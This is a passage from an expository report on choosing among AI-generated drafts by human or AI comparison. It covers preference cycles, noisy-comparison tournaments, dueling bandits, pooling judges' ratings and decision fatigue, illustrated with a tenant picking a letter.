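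Xing looked for cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 32 models. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 2.5% expected from noise, and a gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). The votes combine many people and many kinds of request, as Xing acknowledges, so majority preferences may form cycles even if no individual's preferences do. A single ranking still fits the votes well and loses very little information.

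Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, did test individuals, though with images. Ten professional designers compared AI-generated posters, logos and similar work, four designs at a time. The released data contain 3,600 individual rankings, or 14,400 triples, with no cycles. If the designers had made new errors as large as the tenant's in every comparison, there would have been more than a thousand cycles. They probably formed one impression of each image and kept to it, and they continued comparing until their ranking had settled. The result shows that a person's choices can form an order within one sitting, but not that the person would give the same ranking a week later.

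None of these studies measured how often one person's own choices between AI-written texts form cycles.

Researchers have measured AI judges far more often than people, and the AI figures don't transfer to people. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found fewer cycles in more capable models. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports average rates of only 0.8–4.1%, but when one model judged fluency, two thirds of the documents had at least one cycle. Feng and colleagues reduced order violations by 11% by having the AI judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair. No one has tested whether this helps people as much.

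### A test for real cycles

Someone who will use a selection step often can test a selector with about 40 triples, drawn from a pool of 30 or so letters:

1. Choose the triples so that no two share a pair. Otherwise one mistaken choice could create several cycles.
2. Show the 120 pairs in random order on one day, with the pairs from each triple far apart. Don't let the selector see her earlier choices.
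3. Use the agreement rate from her retest to look up the expected cycle rate. At 68% agreement, noise should produce about five cycles in 40 triples, and ten or more would be surprising.
4. On another day, repeat every triple that formed a cycle, mixed in with others that didn't.

Repeating the comparisons matters most, because someone choosing at random would also produce about ten cycles. Under Thurstone's Case V, the chance that noise produces a particular cycle in a given direction is never more than 1 in 8, however close the letters are. If noise alone caused the ten cycles, we would expect at most one or two to recur in the same direction. If four or more do, the selector probably has real cyclic preferences.

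Finding no excess of cycles doesn't prove that she has an order, since a short test may miss the problem. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) therefore assumes there is no order and tests whether the data rule this out. If she picks the better letter in 76% of comparisons for every pair, confirming the order of just three letters takes roughly 15 repeats of each pair. At 55%, it takes more than 400. Confirming an order is therefore only worth attempting for a few finalists that differ clearly.

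If one letter beats each serious rival in repeated comparisons, the selection step can report it as the winner, even if weaker letters form cycles. Otherwise it should report the smallest group of letters that no outside letter reliably beats. In a real cycle, every letter loses to another, so the group has to include the whole cycle. When the top letters are too close to separate, the group includes all of them.

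Such groups may be common. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, and for 79% of the prompts at least two of the three accepted more than one response. The tenant can choose within the group by reading more carefully, adding a requirement she had left out, or drawing lots. If the assistant breaks the tie, she sends the letter it prefers.

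## Organizing comparisons to find the best option

If the tenant never made mistakes and her preferences formed an order, she could find the best of n letters with n − 1 comparisons. She would compare two letters, compare the better one with a third, and continue through the list. Sixteen letters take fifteen comparisons. No method works with fewer, because every letter except the best must lose at least one comparison.

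A knockout tournament also takes fifteen comparisons. The tenant pairs up the letters at random, keeps the eight winners, and repeats this until one letter remains. Without errors, the two methods are equally good. Suppose instead that she picks the better of any two letters 76% of the time, and that her errors are independent. In the knockout, the best letter has to win four comparisons, which happens 0.76⁴, or 33%, of the time. If she goes through the list and keeps the winner of each comparison, the best letter has to win between one and fifteen comparisons, depending on when it comes up, and she ends up with it only 20% of the time.

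### Repeating each comparison

She can improve these odds by comparing each pair several times. In a best-of-five match, the better letter wins 91% of the time, so the best letter wins all four of its matches 68% of the time. This takes 75 comparisons if she always makes all five. Other ways of deciding the matches use her effort better:

| How she decides each match | Comparisons | Finds the best of sixteen |
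|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 15 | 33% |
| One comparison in the first round, then best of three, five and seven | 37 | 55% |
| Best of three | 45 | 53% |
| First letter to lead by two wins | about 47 | 68% |
| First to lead by two in round one, three in round two, four after that | about 69 | 86% |
| Best of five | 75 | 68% |
| First letter to lead by four wins | about 113 | 96% |

Stopping a match once one letter is clearly ahead saves comparisons. Keeping most of the repeat comparisons for the later rounds also helps, because those rounds have few matches and a wrong result there does as much harm as one in an earlier round.

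Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994), in *Computing with Noisy Information*, prove that the best of n options can be found with a number of noisy comparisons proportional to n × log(1/δ), where δ is the chance of ending up with the wrong option. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The obvious approach, repeating each of n − 1 comparisons until all the results are probably right, needs more comparisons. A longer list has more results that could be wrong, so each comparison needs more repeats, and the total grows like n × log(n/δ).

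One of their methods is the tournament in the second row of the table, which they liken to the NBA championship. Each round has half as many matches as the one before and only two more comparisons per match, so the total stays below 3n for a list of any length n. The risk of an upset falls quickly from round to round. With 1,024 letters, this tournament uses 3,049 comparisons and finds the best letter 49% of the time, while a single knockout finds it 6% of the time. Multiplying the comparisons in every match by a number proportional to log(1/δ) reduces the risk of failure to δ.

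Sorting all the letters takes more comparisons than finding the best one. The tenant has to get every pair of neighbours in the right order, and a list of 1,000 letters has 999 such pairs. Each comparison therefore needs more repeats as the list grows, and Feige and colleagues show that sorting n letters requires on the order of n × log(n/δ) comparisons. When she only wants the best letter, a mistake between two letters that would lose anyway does no harm.

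Finding the middle letter also takes many comparisons. Braverman, Mao and Weinberg (2016) show in *Parallel Algorithms for Select and Partition with Noisy Comparisons* that it takes about log n times as many as finding the best or worst, even if a one-in-three chance of failure is acceptable. So if the tenant needs one good letter, she shouldn't ask for an exact ranking or for exactly the better half.

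Feige and colleagues left open how the cost depends on the error rate. If each comparison is wrong with probability p, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, show that as δ gets very small, the average number of comparisons needed approaches

n × ln(1/δ) / D, where D = (1 − 2p) × ln((1 − p)/p)

D measures how much one comparison reveals. It is 0.60 at the tenant's error rate of 24%, but only 0.08 at 40%, where she would need more than seven times as many comparisons. For sixteen letters and a 95% chance of success, the formula gives 80 comparisons at 24%. The formula isn't exact for such a large δ, but a related bound in the same paper shows that any method needs at least about 43 comparisons on average.

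These figures hold only if she chooses each pair based on earlier results. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023), by the same researchers, proves that if she has to fix all the pairs in advance, the number of comparisons she needs grows at least like n² instead of n. When every comparison has the same error rate, only a direct comparison between the best two letters can show which of them is better. She doesn't know beforehand which two those are, so she has to compare every pair.

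### Settling for a letter that is nearly the best

So far, every comparison has been equally hard, but the best two of sixteen letters are close in quality, and the tenant picks the better one only about 63% of the time. Repeating the comparison is a slow way to tell them apart, because random variation in the share of wins shrinks only with the square root of the number of repeats. To be right 91% of the time, she needs five repeats if the better letter wins 76% of comparisons, about 40 if it wins 60%, and about 170 if it wins 55%. If two letters are equally good, no number of repeats will reliably favor one.

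Falahatgar, Orlitsky and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, avoid this by accepting any option that is close enough to the best. Their method has two settings, ε and δ. The chosen option must win at least 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with the best one, and δ is again the chance of failing. With ε = 0.05, the tenant can accept a letter that loses to the best one up to 55% of the time, which means a letter within about 1.6 points of the best.

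The method assumes that the options have a true order and that the choice rates meet two conditions. When A ranks above B and B ranks above C, strong stochastic transitivity means, as before, that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The stochastic triangle inequality means that A's advantage over C is no larger than A's advantage over B plus B's advantage over C, where an advantage is the amount by which a win rate exceeds 50%.

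The tournament then works as follows:

1. Pair up the options at random.
2. Compare the two options in each pair until one is clearly ahead or the match reaches a limit, then keep the one with more wins. The limit is ln(2/δ′) / (2ε′²), where ε′ and δ′ are the closeness and risk of failure allowed in that round.
3. Repeat with the winners until one option remains, reducing ε′ by about a fifth and halving δ′ each round.

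The best option may lose a match, but probably only to one that is within ε′ of it. By strong transitivity, the best option still in the tournament is then at least as close. By the triangle inequality, the losses from the separate rounds add up to no more than the sum of the ε′ values, and Falahatgar and colleagues choose these so that the sum stays below ε. A smaller ε′ means longer matches, but the number of matches halves each round, so later rounds don't dominate the cost. The total is proportional to

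(n/ε²) × (1 + log(1/δ))

Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of comparisons. The constant factor is also large. For sixteen letters, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the match limits add up to about 500,000 comparisons. Most matches would stop much sooner, but even if the better letter won 76% of comparisons in every match, the tournament would take about 1,500. The rule of leading by four wins needs only 113 because it relies on knowing the error rate in advance. The theorem is useful for seeing how the number of comparisons depends on ε, but the procedure takes too many for a tenant to use.

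Simulations by Falahatgar and colleagues show the advantage of tolerating near-ties. In one, the best of fifteen options won 60% of its comparisons, and the others were almost equal to each other. As the others got closer, an older method that had to separate them needed many more comparisons, while the new method, which tolerates near-ties, needed hardly any more.

### When a repeat brings nothing new

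All these results assume that errors are independent, so a second comparison of the same two letters is as informative as the first. But as in a retest, the tenant may remember her first choice or repeat a mistake for the same reason, such as an opening line she loves.

In the extreme case, she forms one impression of each letter and keeps it for the whole sitting, as the designers who ranked AI-generated images seem to have done. The letter that impressed her most then wins every knockout, and she would have picked the same one from the full list. She finds the best letter about 40% of the time and gains 12.9 points, whether she makes 15 comparisons or 75. Best-of-five matches no longer give her a 68% chance of finding it.

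If half the variance of her errors lasts through the sitting and half is new each time, repeating comparisons can remove only the new half. Her gain could then at most approach 14.8 points, compared with 17.7 for a selector who makes no errors. Repeating the comparison on another day helps more if she has forgotten her first impression. Asking different people can also help, unless they make the same mistake.

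In *The Importance of Being Expert*, Anagnostopoulos, Becchetti and colleagues (2015) found that collecting more answers helps with some comparisons but not others. They paid people online to say which of two pictures had fewer dots, or which of two cars cost more, and collected at least 21 answers for each pair. With dots, the majority was right nearly every time once enough people had answered, even when the counts differed by less than 10%. With cars whose prices differed by up to 20%, the majority was right only 60–70% of the time, and adding people didn't help. The researchers conclude that such questions need experts, but part of the problem was that they showed people only limited information about each car, which left out some of what determined its price.

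Computer scientists have studied a version in which each pair has its own error, and repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can do better than an approximate order, in which the most misplaced option is typically out of position by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the number of options. The paper gives a fast method that achieves this when the error rate is below 25%, which just includes the tenant's 24%.

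Comparing a letter with many different rivals still helps here, because each pairing has a separate error. If the tenant compares all 120 pairs once, the best letter wins 11.4 of its fifteen comparisons on average, the second-best 10.9 and the third-best 10.4. These totals typically vary by 1.6 wins either way, so the letter with the most wins is probably near the top but often isn't the best. A misleading opening line would distort the ranking more than the errors in this model do, because it would help the same letter against every rival.

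### Arbitrary answers below a threshold

A more pessimistic model does not assume that errors are random. In *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2009), a person always picks the better option if the gap in quality exceeds some threshold, a strict version of the just-noticeable difference. Below the threshold, the person may give any answer, including the most harmful one.

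Suppose the threshold is 9 points and three letters have qualities of 68, 59 and 50. The tenant might choose the 50 over the 59 and the 59 over the 68, since both gaps are too small for her to judge, and then correctly choose the 68 over the 50. Each letter then has one win and one loss, so the comparisons don't distinguish them, and any fixed procedure might return the 50. Ajtai and colleagues conclude that no fixed procedure can guarantee a result less than two thresholds below the best.

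Comparing every pair and choosing the letter with the most wins guarantees a letter within two thresholds of the best. If letter X is more than two thresholds better than letter Y, then X beats Y and every letter that Y beats, so Y can't finish with the most wins. A single knockout is less safe because, in every round, the best remaining letter can lose to one that is a full threshold worse. With sixteen letters and four rounds, the winner could be four thresholds, or 36 points, below the best.

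Ajtai and colleagues also give a method that guarantees a result within two thresholds of the best, using at most 2n^1.5 comparisons for n options. For a hundred options that is 2,000, compared with 4,950 to compare every pair, but for sixteen it is 128, which is more than the 120 needed for every pair. *Maximum Selection and Sorting with Adversarial Comparators* (Acharya, Falahatgar and colleagues, 2018) gives a more practical method for short lists. The selector picks a letter at random, compares it with all the others and keeps only those that beat it. She repeats this with the remaining letters until nothing beats the one she picked. This method has the same guarantee and takes fewer than 2n comparisons on average, or fewer than 32 for sixteen letters. The average holds only if her answer for each pair is settled in advance, as it is when her impressions are stable and repeating a comparison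 is useless.

For the tenant, two thresholds are about 18 points, as large as the average gap between the best of sixteen letters and a random one. The guarantee is therefore of little use to her, though it would be more useful if the letters differed more. Her results should be much better than the worst case, because her errors on close pairs don't systematically favour the worst letters.

### Letting earlier answers decide the next pair

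Dueling bandit methods use the results so far to choose which pair to compare next. "One-armed bandit" is slang for a slot machine, and the classic bandit problem is deciding which of several machines to play. In the dueling version, the player learns only which of two options won a comparison. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) explains that some of these methods are designed to find the best option with as few comparisons as possible. Others are designed to minimise regret, which is how much worse the options shown to people along the way are than the best one. The first goal suits the tenant, because she sends only one letter. The second might matter more for a website that shows each visitor two answers.

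Many of these methods need only a Condorcet winner, not a complete order. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other in more than half of their comparisons. A standard bound on the number of comparisons is proportional to log(1/δ) times the sum of 1/Δ² over all rivals, where δ is the allowed probability of error and Δ is the amount by which the winner's rate against a rival exceeds 50%. If the best letter beats fourteen rivals 76% of the time and one rival 55% of the time, the close rival contributes 400 to the sum and the other fourteen together contribute 207.

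The selector can sometimes eliminate a close rival without settling its match with the best letter. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, point out that any clear defeat rules an option out, so a bad loss to some third letter is enough. Their method looks for letters that beat the rival badly, and they prove that it needs close to the fewest comparisons possible. It saves no comparisons if strong transitivity holds, because then no letter beats the rival more often than the best letter does.

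Bandit methods also assume that each comparison has a new, independent error and that preferences stay the same throughout. These assumptions are more plausible when thousands of a product's users make the comparisons than when one tenant makes them all.

### What is worth the selector's time

The number of comparisons is a poor measure of effort when options take long to read, so the table below counts reading time instead. It is based on the earlier model, in which the tenant reaches an accuracy of 0.73 after spending two minutes on a letter, and on the assumption that each rereading brings a new error. The figures for the knockouts are rough estimates.

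| What she does with sixteen letters | Reading time | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|
| Picks from a grid after opening six or seven | 13 minutes | 9.7 points |
| Reads and rates each letter once | 32 minutes | 12.9 points |
| Runs a single knockout, rereading both letters in each match | 1 hour | about 14 points |
| Rates each letter after four minutes of reading | 64 minutes | 14.8 points |
| Rates each letter after two minutes, then spends eight more on each of the best four | 64 minutes | between 15 and 16 points |
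| Runs a best-of-five knockout, rereading every time | 5 hours | about 16 points |

Picking from a grid is sensible when a mistake does little harm, or when people can take in every option at a glance, as with logos. Its main weakness with documents is that people leave many of them unread.

A knockout ensures that every option is compared at least once. It suits images, headlines and other options that take a few seconds to compare, because the selector also has time to repeat the later matches. It is a poor use of an hour when the options are page-long letters. It also discards half the letters after comparing each only once, so one careless choice can eliminate the best.

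Rating the letters takes one reading of each and leaves a record. The tenant can rate them again next week and average the two scores for each letter, or add a seventeenth letter without starting over. It is hard to keep the scale steady from the first letter to the last.

Shortlisting and then comparing makes the best use of an hour, because the careful reading goes to letters that have a real chance of winning. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues similarly recommend having cheap workers discard the clearly inferior options and experts compare the rest. They add that the "expert" can simply stand for extra effort, such as looking something up. The tenant could skim all sixteen letters, then check the finalists against her lease and compare them side by side. The second stage has to add new information. If she only rereads the finalists in the same frame of mind, the errors that put them on the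 shortlist will also determine the winner.

Their analysis also suggests how long the shortlist should be. If u letters, including the best, are too close to the best for a quick reading to separate, the shortlist needs at most 2u − 1 letters. Among sixteen letters, the tenant typically can't reliably separate the top three, so she should keep up to five.

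## Pooling several judges

Averaging the tenant's ratings with other people's can cancel noise that she can't remove by rereading the letters. But this takes more reading, and the others may want a different letter.

### Averaging ratings

Suppose n people rate every draft, all want the same kind of letter, and make independent errors with variance τ². The average of their errors has variance τ²/n, so the reliability of their average rating is

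σ² / (σ² + τ²/n)

Let r be the reliability of one person's rating, σ²/(σ² + τ²). Dividing the top and bottom of the expression above by σ² + τ² gives

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Charles Spearman and William Brown published it separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a longer psychological test would be. Under these assumptions, r is also the correlation between two judges' ratings of the same drafts.

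| Judges | Reliability of the average | Accuracy | Gain from sixteen drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 14.8 points |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 15.6 points |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 16.3 points |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 17.0 points |

The second judge adds almost 2 points, while the sixth to tenth together add less than 1. Solving the formula for n gives the number of judges needed for a target reliability R:

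n = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

An accuracy of 0.9 requires a reliability of 0.81. That takes four judges if their ratings correlate at 0.54, but 23 if they correlate at 0.16, as the students' rankings of replies about Ukraine did.

Experts' judgments may need pooling as much as anyone's. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), six senior diabetes clinicians rated answers to questions about patients' glucose data. The reliability of their overall quality scores was 0.27 for one clinician and 0.53 for the average of three. (The second figure follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula, so it isn't a separate test of the formula.) By this measure, the average of three clinicians was about as accurate as the tenant is alone.

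### Majority votes

The Condorcet jury theorem, from the same 1785 work as the paradox about majority cycles, covers judges who only vote. Suppose an odd number of people, n, choose between two options, and each independently picks the better one with probability p. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

over every i greater than n/2, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. If p is above 1/2, this probability rises towards certainty as n grows. If p is below 1/2, it falls towards zero.

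With p = 0.76, a majority vote of three people is right 85% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 91% of the time. But the tenant's 76% is an average over easy and hard pairs, and on a hard pair all the voters are more likely to be wrong. Under the normal model, which allows for this, the figures fall to 82% for three voters and 85% for five. Averaging the same people's ratings raises them to 84% and 88%, because ratings also record how much better one letter seemed.

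The theorem also shows how voting can make a bias worse. Only 11% of the participants who judged two drones from pictures picked the better one. A majority of five such people would be right about 1% of the time.

### Errors that judges share

Judges may make the same mistakes because they have similar habits or lack the same information. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

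τ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

More judges shrink the second term but not the first. The panel is worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent judges, which can never exceed 1/ρ, and its reliability can never exceed

σ² / (σ² + ρ × τ²)

For example, suppose the tenant's neighbours all tend to overrate letters with a warm opening, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.3. Pooling five of them is then as reliable as pooling 2.3 independent judges, and no number of them can match more than 3.3. The reliability of their pooled judgment can't rise above 0.80, so their gain from choosing among sixteen drafts can't exceed 15.8 points, compared with 17.7 for an error-free selector.

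Shared errors also make a panel look more reliable than it is. The correlation between these neighbours' ratings is 0.68 because they share mistakes as well as agreeing on quality. Putting 0.68 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.91 for five judges, but the true figure is 0.73.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that the limits on the precision and value of information from dependent sources "tend to be remarkably low". Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that courtroom juries and many expert panels break the assumption that judges are independent, because their members all see the same evidence. Similarly, if nobody on the tenant's panel has read the lease, adding another neighbour who hasn't read it won't reveal that a letter misstates its terms. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replace Condorcet's theorem with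 a more modest one, in which large crowds remain fallible but still do better than small groups.

AI judges make many of the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven companies decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

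*SynthAVE* (2026) found nearly the same correlation, 0.36, among 21 AI judges of product data, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent judges. This panel did outperform every individual judge. Errors were more correlated within a model family (0.53) than across families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. Kohli found that model family made only a small difference, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

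Kohli estimates that ten people on the same kinds of task are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges. This comparison favours people because the human majority defined the correct answer, so any mistake that most people shared counted as correct.

### More judges or more options

Someone who can afford sixteen judgments could have one person rate sixteen drafts or four people rate the same four. Multiplying the pooled accuracy by m(k) gives the gain, in units of σ:

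| Judges and options | Reliability 0.54 | Reliability 0.3 | Reliability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge, 16 options | 1.29 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| 2 judges, 8 options | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 4 judges, 4 options | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 8 judges, 2 options | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

At the tenant's reliability, it is best to use the judgments to rate more options. At a reliability of 0.3, adding a second judge helps as much as doubling the number of options, and at 0.1, having two judges rate eight options works best. The formula is the same as the one for dividing reading time, with extra judges in place of extra minutes.

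The table assumes that judges' errors are independent and that a judge's noise does not rise with k. If judges shared errors, adding options would become more useful relative to adding judges. Noise that rose with k would have the opposite effect, as would leaving some options unread. For example, if the single judge reads only six or seven of the sixteen drafts, the gain drops to about 0.97σ, barely above the 0.93σ that four judges gain from reading four drafts each.

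Four people can also split the sixteen drafts, reading four each. Every draft is still considered, but one may win because it went to the most generous reader. Having everyone rate the same two or three extra letters gives a rough check on who is generous.

### Averaging one person's judgments

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second, different guess to each question. One group gave it immediately and the other three weeks later.

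Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with students in Belgium. They report these average squared errors for both studies:

| Study and delay | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Replication, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
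| Replication, three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average was more accurate than either guess every time, even though the second guess was worse than the first. In the original study, waiting three weeks doubled the improvement over the first guess, from 47 to 95. In the replication, that improvement was about the same with and without the delay (50 and 48). Steegen and colleagues found a larger improvement over the second guess after a delay, however, and conclude that the evidence for waiting is mixed.

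The table implies that the errors in a person's two guesses had a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 without a delay between guesses and 0.55 to 0.7 with a delay. If later guesses followed the same pattern, even an unlimited number from one person would be worth less than two independent guesses. For factual questions, asking a second person is therefore usually more useful than asking the same person again.

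The comparison is less clear for the tenant's own letter, because a lasting opinion about tone, unlike one about airports, may be part of what she wants rather than an error. Averaging her ratings from two days removes some passing error without bringing in anyone else's taste.

### Discussion between two people

Bahador Bahrami and colleagues tested pairs of people in 2010. In the procedure described in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, both people saw two displays of six striped patches for 85 milliseconds each, then separately said which display contained a patch with stronger contrast. If they disagreed, they talked freely until they settled on an answer. The researchers' later account, *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, reports that the pairs did significantly better than their better member alone.

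Their explanation is that partners tell each other how confident they are. In the resulting model, which *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* sets out,

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

where s₁ and s₂ measure how steeply each person's accuracy rises with the size of the difference. Two equally sensitive people gain 41%, exactly what averaging their impressions would bring. If one is less than 41% as sensitive as the other, the pair does worse than its better member.

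According to research cited in *Does interaction matter?*, taking the more confident answer may work even without a conversation. But *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which relying on confidence made two people do worse than one. A neighbour who is wrongly certain that tenants may always withhold rent could talk the tenant into sending the wrong letter, so the tenant should record her own rating before they talk.

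### How many raters AI evaluation needs

Researchers who compare AI models also have to divide a budget between items and raters. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers use one to five raters per item, but that reliable results often need more than ten.

The simulations behind this advice differ widely on how many ratings are needed in total. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even with 1,000 items, distinguishing two models by their average error took at least 25 raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 ratings in total could be enough for every dataset they tried, with a suitable measure and, almost always, more than ten raters per item. The number needed depends on how different the models are and what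 the researchers measure. Korn and Welty recommend more items if researchers only want to know how often a model matches the majority answer, and more raters if the whole range of opinion matters.

These two simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. But a harsh rater is harsh on many items, and adding items for that rater doesn't average the harshness away. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, therefore resampled whole raters along with the items they had judged. They compared a simulated model that matched human raters with a copy in which they had randomly changed 30% of the responses. For comments rated for toxicity, detecting the difference in accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to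 100 when the measure was average error. But for the toxicity comments, one rater per item was still best for measuring accuracy.

A selection step doesn't necessarily need ten judges. If a judge rates every draft too harshly by the same amount, the same draft still wins. For the tenant's letters, going from three judges to ten would take 112 more readings and add only 1.4 points.

### When judges want different things

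Jury theorems assume that one option is objectively correct. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. The best letter for the tenant depends on what she wants, so if the neighbours on her panel want something else, pooling their judgments selects the letter that best fits the panel's average taste.

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, any two tenants' tastes have a correlation of 0.58 and their ratings a correlation of 0.31. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the average of five ratings a reliability of 0.69. That reliability describes how well the panel measures the taste its members share, not how well it serves any one of them. The tenant's gain from sixteen drafts, by her own standard, has two parts:

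| Who rates the drafts | Gain from what all tenants value | Gain from her own particular taste | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She alone | 7.5 points | 5.4 points | 12.9 points |
| She and four others, equally weighted | 11.2 points | 1.6 points | 12.8 points |
| She and four others, with her rating counting about 4.5 times as much as each of theirs | 10.2 points | 3.9 points | 14.1 points |
| Four others without her | 10.8 points | none | 10.8 points |

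With equal weights, reliability rises from 0.31 to 0.69, but the tenant's letter is no better. She also has much less control over the result, because the part that depends on her particular taste drops from 5.4 points to 1.6. A panel without her would need about thirty members to get her as good a letter as she gets by judging alone.

Researchers on AI evaluation have begun to treat disagreement among judges as information. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes recent methods that keep the full distribution of answers instead of inferring a single truth, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) surveys ways of testing predictions against each rater's own answers. A selection step could use such predictions to show different people different drafts, but someone who must send one letter still has to decide whose preferences to follow.

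### Choosing whether to pool

Pooling makes most sense when people share a standard, each judges unreliably and their mistakes differ. A housing charity choosing a template for thousands of tenants meets the first condition better than one tenant does. It should collect the ratings separately and average them. Averaging avoids majority cycles and keeps more information than voting.

Equal weights are fine when the judges are about equally accurate. Otherwise, if they share a standard and their errors are independent, each judge's best weight is inversely proportional to their error variance, τ². Suppose one judge has a reliability of 0.54 and the other 0.2. A plain average lowers the gain from sixteen drafts to 11.9 points, a point less than the better judge gets alone. Giving the better judge 4.7 times the weight raises the gain to 13.5 points. In general, a plain average of two ratings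 is worse than the better rating alone if the other rating has more than three times its error variance.

The weights given to judges have to come from retests or comparisons with careful judgments, since a judge's confidence is a poor substitute. Weights also can't remove errors that all the judges share. Weighting Kohli's nine models by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

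When the result is for one person and tastes differ, that person should make the final choice. If a tenant is choosing which letter to send, for example, other people can help by pointing out problems that matter whatever her taste, such as a wrong date or a claim that her lease contradicts. She can then correct her ratings without averaging in anyone else's preference for a friendlier letter.

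## Watching for decline over long runs of choices

Unlike the tenant, who chooses a letter once, a caseworker at a housing charity might choose letters for other people all day. His last choice may be worse than his first, even if he compares only a few drafts each time. Decision fatigue is the idea that making decisions is tiring in itself and makes later decisions worse. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, describe it as a gradual shift toward decisions that take less mental effort. For the caseworker, that might mean sending the top draft without comparing it with the others.

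### Fatigue and its lookalikes

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* how decisions could get worse over a long run of choices. Hard thinking becomes more unpleasant the longer it lasts, so people gather less information about each case and therefore rely more on what they already expected.

Other changes over a working day can look like the effect of making many choices. One is a decline in vigilance, which means missing more of the rare events one is watching for. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour, although the task involved almost no deciding.

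| Change | Accuracy | Speed | Reliance on the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision fatigue | Falls as decisions add up, recovers with rest | Often faster, but tired people may also slow down | Rises |
| Boredom | Falls, recovers when the work becomes more interesting | Faster or erratic | Rises |
| Time pressure | Falls, recovers once there is more time | Faster | Rises |
| Falling vigilance | Falls mainly for rare problems | Slower to notice problems | Rises if the default is to let things pass |
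| Learning | Rises or holds steady | Faster | May rise, if the default is usually right |

A person may choose faster and take the default more often because of either fatigue or learning. If the caseworker discovers that the assistant usually puts its best draft first, he may start taking that draft quickly, with good reason. Telling fatigue from learning requires measuring how good his choices are.

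### The parole study

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence for decision fatigue. It covers 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, made by eight Israeli judges over 50 days. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, spent roughly six minutes on each, and took two food breaks. They granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session, nearly none by the end, and about 65% again after a break.

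Danziger and colleagues treat refusing a prisoner's request as the default because it leaves him where he is. Refusing also seems to take less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts were almost twice as long for favourable rulings. When the researchers included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed in one analysis, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This suggests that deciding mattered more than the passage of time, but the two are hard to separate because they rise together.

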